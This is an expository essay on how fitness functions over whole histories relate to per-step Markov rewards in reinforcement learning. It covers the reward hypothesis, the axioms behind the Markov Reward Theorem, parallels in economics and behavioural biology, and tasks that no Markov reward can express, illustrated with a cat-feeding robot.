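# Fitness functions over whole lifetimes and per-step reward functions

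## Two ways to score behaviour

Fitness functions and reward functions both score the behaviour of an agent, which is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. A fitness function gives one number to a whole lifetime of behaviour. Computer scientists who breed programs by mutation and selection borrowed the term from evolutionary biology, where fitness is roughly an organism's reproductive success. A reward function gives a number to each step, and the agent's score is the total over all its steps. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, normally uses reward functions. The choice between them affects which tasks a designer can state and how easily an agent can learn them.

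### Four evenings with a cat

Suppose a household robot looks after a cat while the owner is away for four evenings. The cat always empties its bowl within a day, so the robot finds the bowl empty every evening and either fills it or stays on its charger. The situation the agent faces at one step is the *state*, and what it does there is the *action*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may involve chance, such as "toss a coin, and fill the bowl on heads". The sequence of states and actions from the first evening to the last is a *history* (many papers write "trajectory"), and the number of steps in it, here four, is the *horizon*, H.

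The simplest scoring rule the owner could use gives a *reward* of 1 for each evening the robot fills the bowl and 0 for each evening it does not. This reward is *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the current state and action. The *return* of a history is the sum of its rewards. Designers often multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a meal on the first evening counts for 1, on the second for 0.9 and on the third for 0.81. Discounting keeps the total finite when an agent runs for ever, and it makes the agent prefer earlier rewards.

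But perhaps the owner really cares about following the vet's advice that a cat can safely miss one meal but should not miss two in a row. A fitness function can encode that directly by giving 1 to any history in which the cat never goes two evenings in a row without food, and 0 to all others. Here are two histories scored under both rules.

| History | Actions | Return, no discount | Return, γ = 0.9 | Fitness |
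|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fill, skip, fill, skip | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 1 |
| B | fill, fill, skip, skip | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.90 | 0 |

The plain return gives the two histories the same score and the discounted return scores B higher, while the fitness function passes A and fails B. Changing the size of the rewards does not help. A robot that fills the bowl every evening has fitness 1, and so does a robot that skips any single evening. For a sum of rewards to match this, the reward for filling the bowl could not be larger than the reward for skipping it on any evening. But then a robot that never fed the cat would also score 1.

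The disagreement may not matter in practice. If the robot can fill the bowl every evening, doing so maximises the return, and the cat is fine. The disagreement matters when something is scarce. If the dispenser holds only two portions, a robot that maximises the discounted return serves them on the first two evenings, which produces history B.

Whether a score can be written as a sum of rewards also depends on what the state includes. If the robot's state recorded whether the cat ate yesterday and whether it has already missed two meals in a row, the owner could write this fitness function as a sum of rewards.

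### The general definition

The most suitable definition of fitness for this subject comes from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), an article about where the rewards of animals and artificial agents come from. A fitness function F takes the history h of an agent's whole lifetime and returns a single number, F(h). Otherwise the function "may take any form", and the article explicitly includes functions that look like discounted sums of rewards. *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, an earlier conference paper by three of the same authors (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), gives the same definition and allows histories of infinite length.

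A return is therefore one kind of fitness function. If an animal's fitness is the number of its children, a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 at every other moment adds up to the same number.

The experiments in both papers use fitness functions of this additive kind. In the 2010 article, the agent wanders a small grid with two boxes, opens them and eats the food inside, and its fitness is a count of the food it has eaten. In the 2009 paper, a similar agent needs both food and water, and its fitness goes up by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Both agents learn with a discount factor of 0.99, but Singh and colleagues stress that the discount is a setting of the agent and does not enter into the fitness. Food eaten late in life counts in full, whatever γ the learning algorithm uses. The researchers separated fitness from reward for a different reason, which is that an agent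 can end up with more fitness when it learns from a reward other than fitness itself.

### From scoring histories to scoring policies

A designer chooses a policy, and the history that results also depends on chance, in the policy or in the world. An *objective* is a score for a policy, and it can relate to the scores of histories in more than one way.

An objective is *decomposable* if it is the expected value (the average over chance) of a sum of Markov per-step rewards, with or without a discount. "Serve as many meals as possible" is decomposable. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a decomposable objective.

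A *history-level* objective is the expected value of F(h), where F may have any form. One example is to make it as likely as possible that the cat never misses two meals in a row. Decomposable objectives are the special case in which F is a sum.

A *policy-level* objective depends on the whole distribution of histories that a policy produces, and averaging scores for single histories cannot reproduce it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes that the unique best policy, and in a single round no fitness function does either. The expected score of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the scores for rock, paper and scissors, so it can never beat the best of the three. A single round can't show whether the player chose at random, because randomness is a property of the policy.

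The border between history-level and policy-level objectives is easy to miss, because the same formula can fall on either side of it. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, work with objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Write d for the visit frequencies in one history and f for the function that scores them. If f is linear, it is just a weighted sum of visits, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. If f is not linear, there are two different things one could mean:

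- E[f(d)]: score the visits of each history separately, then average the scores. This is a history-level objective.
- f(E[d]): average the visits over all histories, then score the average once. This is a policy-level objective.

Suppose a robot should patrol two rooms evenly, and let f be the entropy of its visits, which measures how evenly they are spread. The robot's policy is to toss a coin at the start, go to the left or right room accordingly, and stay there. Each history covers only one room and has entropy 0, so E[f(d)] is 0, the worst possible score. The average over many histories is half left and half right, so f(E[d]) is 1 bit, the best possible score.

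This distinction matters to anyone who will run the robot only a few times. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a policy tuned for the average visits can be significantly worse than the best available policy when it is judged on a limited number of real runs. The problem disappears when f is linear, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. I suspect this is why textbook treatments, which use sums, rarely need to make the distinction.

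### Form, feedback and search

The form of the objective, the timing of feedback and the search algorithm are separate choices, and nearly every combination turns up in practice. "Fitness" therefore doesn't imply evolution, and "reward" doesn't imply feedback at every step, though people often use the words that way.

Suppose the owner wants as many meals served as possible and, on coming home, counts the empty tins. The objective is a sum over evenings, but the feedback is one number at the end, and the robot can't tell from it which evenings went well. This is *outcome feedback*: a single score or comparison that arrives after the history is over. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study it for agents that learn from a fixed set of old records, such as whether a patient recovered or whether a checker accepted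 a proof. They first keep the ordinary sum of rewards as the objective but hide the individual rewards, so that each history carries one label whose average equals its return. They then change the objective to an "all-success" one, in which every step either succeeds or fails and the history's score is the product of the steps, so one failure makes the score zero. The learner sees one number per history in both settings, but learning is far harder in the all-success case, so describing both only as "reward at the end" leaves out an important difference.

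A per-step reward function can give all its feedback at the end. For example, a program that learns chess from wins and losses may get a reward of 1 for winning and nothing for any move before that. This is still a per-step reward function because the final position shows who won. But in the cat example, the bowl looks the same on the fourth evening whether or not the cat went hungry earlier in the week, so a reward that evening for good care would have to depend on the history.

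An evolutionary algorithm can maximise a plain sum of rewards. Lorenc and Neruda (2025), in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to control a simulated walking humanoid and to play an Atari game. Their evolution strategy makes many randomly altered copies of the current network, runs each copy through whole episodes, and shifts the network's weights towards the alterations that scored well. A copy's fitness is its mean return over several episodes. Although the score arrives only after an episode ends, the objective is the same expected sum of rewards that textbook methods use.

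*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced this algorithm, lists among its advantages that it is unaffected by delayed rewards and needs neither discounting nor a value function (an estimate of the return still to come from each state). These properties of the search method make evolution strategies a natural candidate when the objective is not a sum of per-step rewards, but using the method does not change an objective that is such a sum.

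The same separation holds for language models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two ways of tuning a model on reward. One is an evolution strategy, which perturbs the model's weights and computes no gradients. The other is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a gradient-based method that samples several answers and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Someone who knows only which of these methods a laboratory used does not know what it was trying to maximise.

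### The same quantity under other names

Several fields score histories, each with its own vocabulary. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the following equivalent terms.

| Field | Score for a whole history | Score for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning | −1 × cost | −1 × cost |
| Control theory | −1 × cost | −1 × cost |
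| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no term |
| Utility theory | utility | no term |
| Optimisation | objective | no term |

The minus signs appear because planning and control engineering minimise cost, while the other fields maximise a score. The last column has gaps because evolutionary algorithms, utility theory and optimisation have no standard word for the score of a step, which makes sense, since nothing in those fields requires the total to come from steps.

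Knox and colleagues add that the match is not exact. In evolutionary algorithms, "fitness" usually refers to a policy's score, which may be the mean over the histories the experimenter sampled rather than the true expected value used in reinforcement learning. Lorenc and Neruda use the word this way, while Singh and colleagues apply it to a single history. The difference matters only when a policy's score is not an average of its histories' scores, as with policy-level objectives such as the patrol above.

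### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. He called this the *reward hypothesis*. If every goal worth having could be written as a sum of rewards, as the hypothesis roughly implies, the broader notion of fitness would be little more than a convenience.

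The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if this description is combined with the reward hypothesis, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the whole field.

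The reward hypothesis is close to trivial if a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because almost any score for a history can then be written as a sum of rewards. The dispute is about Markov rewards, and Bowling and colleagues prove that the hypothesis holds for them only when the goal meets certain conditions.

The opposing view is that a task is often a judgement on a whole history of behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by describing a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice starts with a task in mind, then has to find a reward function that conveys it to Bob, so the task itself need not be a sum of per-step rewards. For example, she might rank whole histories by whether Bob safely reaches a goal in under thirty steps or, failing that, gets to a subgoal in under twenty.

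Engineers also score behaviour over whole runs in more practical settings. Knox and colleagues observe that much of the value of a car journey comes at its end, depending on whether the passengers have arrived. They prefer to reason about scores for whole drives because they find the consequences easier to see. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) deals with agents whose task is to satisfy a formal rule about a complete run. The reward may be a yes or no on whether the run satisfied the rule, or a count of how many times it did. Such a reward usually cannot be split into local rewards that depend on the current state and action.

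None of this refutes Sutton by itself, since a person may think of a task as a whole even when a sum of rewards could capture it. Bowling and colleagues also start from preferences over histories, and ask when a sum of rewards can reproduce them.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) raise a more radical doubt, though they say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, each viable in its own niche, and in their view there is no fact about which is better. If some goals are like that, they don't provide a complete ranking of outcomes, so neither a reward function nor a fitness function can represent them. F(h) is a single number, so any two histories must rank as better, worse or equal, just as they must under a sum of rewards.

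## When a score for a whole history can be rewritten as per-step rewards

A person with a goal can usually compare outcomes before putting numbers on them. For example, a week in which the cat missed one meal went better than a week in which it missed two in a row. Bowling and colleagues derive rewards from such comparisons in two stages. If the comparisons meet four standard conditions, each history can be given a score that reflects them. If they also meet a fifth, that score can be written as a sum of Markov rewards.

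### From comparisons to a score

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the four standard conditions, or axioms, in the 1940s. The axioms concern *lotteries*, which here are probability distributions over histories. An owner who chooses a policy for the robot is choosing a lottery.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
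- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some score u(h). To find u, we score the best history 1 and the worst 0. The score of any history h in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting h for certain and a lottery that gives the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. The continuity condition guarantees that such a p exists. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

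The sizes of the scores therefore matter as well as their order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which a safe drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A journey with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked. The two options tie when the chance of a crash is one in six. Someone who ranks the three outcomes in the same order but finds that risk far too high needs different scores.

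The score u is a fitness function, and the four axioms are the conditions under which a person's objective is history-level. Policy-level objectives don't meet these conditions. For example, someone who rates rock, paper and scissors equally but prefers an even mixture to any one of them violates the independence axiom.

### Rewards that depend on the whole past

Once a score exists, anyone can turn it into rewards. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more step t, and let the reward for that step be the change in the score:

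r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the empty history, because the intermediate scores cancel. Suppose the owner's score starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good as soon as the cat misses two meals in a row. In the history "fill, fill, skip, skip" the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. In "fill, skip, fill, skip" they are all 0. The owner skips the meal on the last evening in both histories, but the reward for that evening differs, so this reward is not Markov.

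The cat's owner needs to remember only a little. But if the rule were that the cat should never eat the same dinner twice in its life, the owner would have one more dinner to remember every evening. Bowling and colleagues point out that the rewriting generally requires remembering the whole history, and may be beyond any agent or observer with limited resources.

Per-step rewards may also give the agent no new information before the last step. An owner who cares only about complete histories can give every unfinished history a score of 0. The reward is then 0 at every step except the last, where it equals F(h).

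### The fifth axiom

To get Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns putting a step t in front of a history h, written t·h. In the simplest version, γ equals 1. Suppose a fair coin will decide between two histories, A and B, and a person has to put t in front of one of them before the coin is tossed. The axiom requires the person not to care which. A, B and t each have a one-half chance of happening either way, and the choice only affects which history t delays.

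The general version lets the step shrink the importance of whatever follows it. In terms of scores, it is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. If A beats B by 10 points and γ(t) is 0.5, then t followed by A beats t followed by B by 5. The factor may differ from one kind of step to another, but for a given t it has to be the same for every pair of histories that could follow. Bowling and colleagues express the same condition through preferences alone, using coins weighted in the ratio 1 to γ(t), so that the axiom does not assume the score it helps to construct.

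The theorem follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, with a score of 0, and call the score of the single step t its reward, r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

By the *Markov Reward Theorem*, preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if rewards and discounts of this form reproduce them. The equation has the same form as the *Bellman equation*, which most planning and learning methods rely on and which gives a state's value as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A constant γ below 1 gives the familiar discounted return, a constant γ of 1 gives a plain total, and a step with γ = 0 effectively ends the episode because later rewards don't count toward the score.

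With ten possible kinds of step and a horizon of 20, there are 10^20 histories to score, but under the theorem a designer needs only two numbers for each kind of step, 20 in all. The designer can find them from very short histories. The score of t alone is r(t), and the score of t twice in a row is r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so the two scores determine γ(t) whenever r(t) is not zero. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that works from comparisons among such one-step and two-step histories.

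### One task that fits and two that do not

Suppose every step must succeed, as in a proof that a single false line ruins. Let g(t) be 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails. The natural score is the product of all the g(t), which is 1 for a flawless history and 0 for any other. Subtracting 1 leaves the ranking alone and gives the empty history the required score of 0. The theorem's equation then holds with

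r(t) = g(t) − 1 and γ(t) = g(t)

A successful step earns 0 and gives the future a weight of 1. A failed step earns −1 and gives the future a weight of 0. We can check this on the history "succeed, fail, succeed" by working backwards. The last step scores 0. The failure before it gives −1 + 0 × 0 = −1, and the first success gives 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1. This matches the product, which is 0, minus 1.

A plain sum of per-step rewards could not do this, since two failures would lower the score twice as much as one. The task can be split into per-step rewards only because the discount may change from step to step. It is also the "all-success" objective that Ren and Xie found so hard to learn from one label per history, so a task can have a per-step form and still be difficult to learn from outcomes.

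Now suppose an agent picks up two items, each of which may be a or b, and the task is to collect both kinds. The histories ab and ba score 1, while aa and bb score 0. The theorem's equation gives

u(ab) − u(aa) = γ(a) × [u(b) − u(a)] = 1

u(ba) − u(bb) = γ(b) × [u(a) − u(b)] = 1

Since γ cannot be negative, the upper line requires u(a) to be below u(b) and the lower line requires u(a) to be above u(b). No choice of rewards or discounts satisfies both, however the designer scores the unfinished histories a and b. The contradiction arises because the better second item depends on the first. It disappears if the state records what the agent has already collected.

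The vet's rule for the cat fails in the same way. The axiom requires two equally good histories to remain equally good when the same step is added to the front of each. Over two evenings, "fill, skip" and "skip, fill" are equally good. But with a "skip" added to the front of each, "skip, fill, skip" is still acceptable while "skip, skip, fill" is not.

### Earlier routes to the same equation

Economists reached nearly the same result decades earlier, by asking how people should rank streams of consumption. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of streams. Two of the postulates, set out in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, resemble the fifth axiom. Under *stationarity*, two streams that begin with the same consumption rank in the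 same order as their remainders would if they began today. Under *non-complementarity*, what a person consumes first does not affect how they rank possible futures, and the future does not affect how they rank what comes first. "Collect both" violates non-complementarity, because a is worth more when b follows.

Koopmans considered only outcomes known with certainty. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, added lotteries and assumed that consumption today does not affect how a person ranks gambles over later consumption. Together with stationarity, this gives U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y), where c is consumption today, y is the rest of the stream and B(c) is less than 1. The Markov Reward Theorem, published forty years later, has the same equation in different symbols. To get the textbook sum with a constant discount, Epstein had to add the reverse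 assumption, that later consumption does not affect how a person ranks gambles over the first two periods.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) extends this work to reinforcement learning. Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The central axiom, *dynamic consistency*, requires an agent to rank its plans for later the same way just before and just after it acts. The resulting discount depends on the state and action and may exceed 1 at some steps, provided the distant future eventually stops mattering. Economists had ruled out discounts above 1 because an agent that repeated the same step forever would have a score that grew without limit. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot keep making the same pawn move.

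Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, rank lotteries over histories and state the condition most simply. Their axiom of *memorylessness* requires that an agent in a given state rank its possible futures the same way whatever path led there. This gives the same equation with a positive multiplier m(t) in place of γ(t). A stronger axiom, *additivity*, sets every multiplier to 1, which leaves a plain sum. Under additivity, an agent can improve each undecided part of a history separately and ignore the parts already settled. A still stronger axiom makes the score depend only on where a history starts and ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and tennis are like this, whereas in gymnastics and figure skating the whole performance counts.

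| Work | What the person ranks | Main added condition | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein | lotteries over consumption streams | today's consumption does not affect the ranking of later gambles | between 0 and 1 |
| Pitis | policies from a starting state | dynamic consistency | positive, sometimes above 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | lotteries over histories | memorylessness | positive, sometimes above 1 |
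| Bowling and colleagues | lotteries over histories | temporal γ-indifference | from 0 to 1 inclusive |

Bowling and colleagues' proof does not cover the zero in the bottom row. They present their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, as equivalent to memorylessness and allow γ to be any non-negative value, but their proof assumes that γ is above zero. When every step must succeed, all futures are equally worthless after a failure, even if some were better than others before it. This violates memorylessness unless the state records the failure, but temporal γ-indifference still holds.

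### Is the axiom a reasonable demand on goals?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for memorylessness by analogy with prediction. In a Markov world the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it also contains everything needed to compare futures. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because engineers usually choose states so that they can predict well, and those states may not record what someone values. For example, knowing that the cat's bowl is empty is enough to predict what will happen if the robot fills it tonight, but the owner also cares whether the cat ate yesterday.

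Breaking the axiom is not irrational either. An agent that tries to collect both a and b can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It plans from the start to pick up whichever item is missing, and it has no reason to change the plan halfway. Bowling and colleagues note that independence alone implies that an agent ranks the continuations of a possible history the same way before and after that history happens.

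The fifth axiom therefore works better as a test of how a designer has described the situation than as a standard of rationality. Similarly, Pitis states separately the assumption that preferences do not depend on time or past events, and shows how to make it true by building an internal state that distinguishes histories that lead to different preferences. The resulting state space may be uncountably large even when the original one is finite. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point by defining preferences only relative to a chosen system of states.

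### Matching the best policy without matching the ranking

These theorems concern the whole ranking of policies, including the order of two bad ones. A designer may care only that the best policy ranks first, which is much easier to achieve.

Pitis illustrates the gap with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but not climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0, and several routes that include jumps also have assigned values. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses the order of those two paths. This happens for every constant γ below 1, even though the original values satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms.

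Yet Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function on the same states gives the true value both to the best policy and to each first action followed by the best policy. The reward for an action is the best value attainable after taking it, minus γ times the expected best value of the next state. A designer would have to solve the problem before being able to write down this reward function. The same is true of a simpler construction by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in which the reward is +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do in that state and −1 otherwise.

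The order of inferior policies matters because a learning agent spends most of its time following them. An agent on the cliff that never discovers the low path would settle on the wrong one of the other two. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for cases in between. It compares a person's ranking of selected lotteries over histories with the ranking that a reward function and discount produce, and it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

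### Births, survival and reproductive value

Lifetime fitness in biology often fits the theorem's equation. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of *reproductive value*. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision* traces the idea to his question of how much people of a given age contribute, on average, to the ancestry of future generations. In the simplest models, an animal's reproductive value is the number of surviving offspring it can expect from now on.

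McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, use reproductive value as a common currency for comparing actions, as McNamara and Houston had proposed in 1986. The animal's state x might be its energy reserves. Its reproductive value is the expected number of surviving offspring it produces in the next period, plus its expected reproductive value afterwards, if it takes the best available action. A dead animal has a value of 0. *A theoretical model for host-controlled regulation of symbiont density* separates out survival by writing the value of an action as B + S × V, where B is the immediate contribution to fitness, S is the probability of surviving the period and V is the reproductive value in the next one. In reinforcement learning terms, B is the reward, S is the discount and V is given by the value function.

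A discount can generally be interpreted as a chance that the episode ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that replacing a discount of 0.9 with a 10% chance of stopping after each step leaves the expected total unchanged.

McNamara and colleagues consider a vole that can stay under cover or come out for food. If it hides, it uses one unit of energy. If it comes out, a predator kills it with probability z, and otherwise it gains e units of food and uses one. The vole has no offspring during this period, so the choice is between V(x − 1) and (1 − z) × V(x + e − 1). Suppose a hungry vole can expect 2 more surviving offspring and a fed one 3. With a 20% risk of death, coming out is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the vole should take the food. With a 40% risk, it is worth 1.8, so the vole should hide. In many settings extra food matters less to a well-fed animal, and the model then predicts that the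 vole should come out only when its reserves are below a threshold, which falls as the danger rises.

Other biological problems resemble the task in which every step must succeed. A small bird in winter has no offspring for months and must avoid starvation and predators every day. Its chance of reaching spring is the product of its daily chances of survival, and its reserves in spring determine how well it can breed.

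A count of offspring is not always the right measure of fitness. McNamara and colleagues mention that offspring may differ in condition, and that an animal that produces them earlier may have a larger share of descendants in the future population. An animal's success may also depend on what the rest of the population does, as when a bird that deserts its brood needs to find another mate. The additive form also requires the state to include whatever carries over, such as the effect of this year's breeding on the immune system next winter.

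### Scores that fit any behaviour

A fitness function can take any form, so it can represent even behaviour that has no goal. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows how to construct such a function for any policy that picks a definite action after every history. The function awards one point whenever an agent does what that policy would have done, and none otherwise. The policy earns a point at every step, and any agent that departs from it earns fewer.

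Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly chosen actions. Each maximises some score over histories, so knowing that an agent maximises such a score doesn't help predict what it will do next. Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI. The argument is roughly that a very intelligent agent would not make choices that others could see were inconsistent, so it would look like a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts that it would look like one but calls this "a vacuous constraint", because the twitching robot also meets it.

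The obvious reply is to restrict which scores count. Suppose a score may depend only on how many meals the cat eats in a week. A robot that served seven meals one week and none the next, with a full dispenser both times, could not be maximising any such score unless seven meals and none scored the same. The exception is needed because every policy maximises a score that is the same for all histories.

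Restricting the scores to sums of Markov rewards is not enough. The twitching robot does the same thing in every state, so one point per twitch is a valid Markov reward for it. The score must instead be limited in what it can be about or how complicated it can be. Shah says that the theory has more content when utilities attach to states of the world at a particular time, though such utilities cannot capture everything people care about. He also expects an agent with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because an agent can explicitly represent only a fairly simple function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that pressure towards consistency does push agents towards pursuing goals, even if consistency alone is compatible with any behaviour.

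Biologists avoid the problem by choosing the score before they look at the behaviour. A vole that came out of hiding only when it was well fed would count against the model of McNamara and colleagues, and nobody could rescue the model by rewarding whatever the vole did. But the prediction applies only in the environment where the behaviour evolved. Some birds prefer to incubate the largest egg available, which probably serves them well in the wild but in experiments can lead them to sit on objects far too big to be eggs.

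## Tasks that no per-step reward can express

Suppose the owner now wants the robot to feed the cat exactly once a day, in the morning or the evening, whichever the robot chooses. If the robot's state records only whether it is morning or evening, no Markov reward can express this request. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that Markov rewards cannot express every task.

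### Three ways to state a task

Naming a goal or a single best policy leaves much of a task unspecified. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice state her task in three richer ways.

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice sorts the deterministic policies, which pick a definite action in every state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
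- *An ordering of policies.* She may rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked.
- *An ordering of histories.* She ranks histories of a fixed length, as the owner does when following the vet's rule about missed meals.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest expected return. It expresses an ordering of policies if their expected returns follow that order. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express.

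The theorem does not hold in every finite environment, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it as if it did. In a world with a single state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### One meal a day

The robot has four deterministic policies. Let m_f and m_s be the rewards for filling the bowl and skipping the meal in the morning, and e_f and e_s the rewards in the evening.

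| Morning, evening | Acceptable? | Return for one day |
|---|---|---|
| fill, skip | yes | m_f + γe_s |
| skip, fill | yes | m_s + γe_f |
| fill, fill | no | m_f + γe_f |
| skip, skip | no | m_s + γe_s |

The top two returns add up to m_f + m_s + γ(e_f + e_s), and so do the bottom two. Every day repeats the first, so the two sums are also equal over the robot's whole lifetime. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value V\*. The values of the two unacceptable policies then also add up to 2V\*. Neither value can exceed V\*, so both equal V\*. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to overfeed the cat or to starve it.

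Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or". The task of collecting both kinds of item, which violated the fifth axiom in the previous section, has the same pattern, but in histories.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The XOR task still can't be expressed, because the values of its two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of its two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be higher. But the looser standard can be met if the owner wants at least one meal a day. An undiscounted reward of 1 per meal gives the four policies values of 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the three acceptable ones all have a higher value than the policy that never feeds the cat. A robot maximizing this reward will always serve two meals, though, even though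 the owner was indifferent between one and two.

The XOR task remains inexpressible even if Alice can choose the discount or change how actions lead from one state to the next. An agent with a suboptimal policy can always improve it by changing its action in one state, and repeating this leads to an optimal policy. If the agent starts from an acceptable policy, every policy along the way must also be acceptable, since it scores at least as well. The agent must therefore be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing its action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. "Fill, skip" and "skip, fill" differ in two states, and both policies between them are unacceptable.

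Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the robot's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, gives an exact condition that explains why no Markov reward can express this task. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if Alice can list the permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. To allow all four directions, every list has to include north, south, east and west, so the lists also permit a robot to wander at random.

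Alice could reward moving north, but then she would be making the choice she wanted to leave to Bob, perhaps before she knows which direction a wall blocks.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that there is none. For each policy, the method computes how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these visit counts multiplied by the rewards. The rewards are the unknowns, and every requirement on them is linear:

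- all acceptable policies have the same return;
- every unacceptable policy falls short of that return by at least ε.

A *linear program*, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then finds the largest possible ε. If this is above zero, the corresponding rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does. In the feeding task, the values of the two unacceptable policies would have to add up to at most 2V\* − 2ε, but they add up to 2V\*, so ε cannot be positive.

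Comparing every pair of policies would take far too long, since 20 states and three actions already give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. The method only has to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, which Abel and colleagues call the *fringe*. If two policies are acceptable in this example, the fringe has at most 80 members. Checking these is enough because an agent that improves an unacceptable policy one state at a time must pass through the fringe to reach an acceptable one.

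The method works only if Alice can use any number as a reward. If she may use only 0 and 1, even deciding whether any such reward function fits a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

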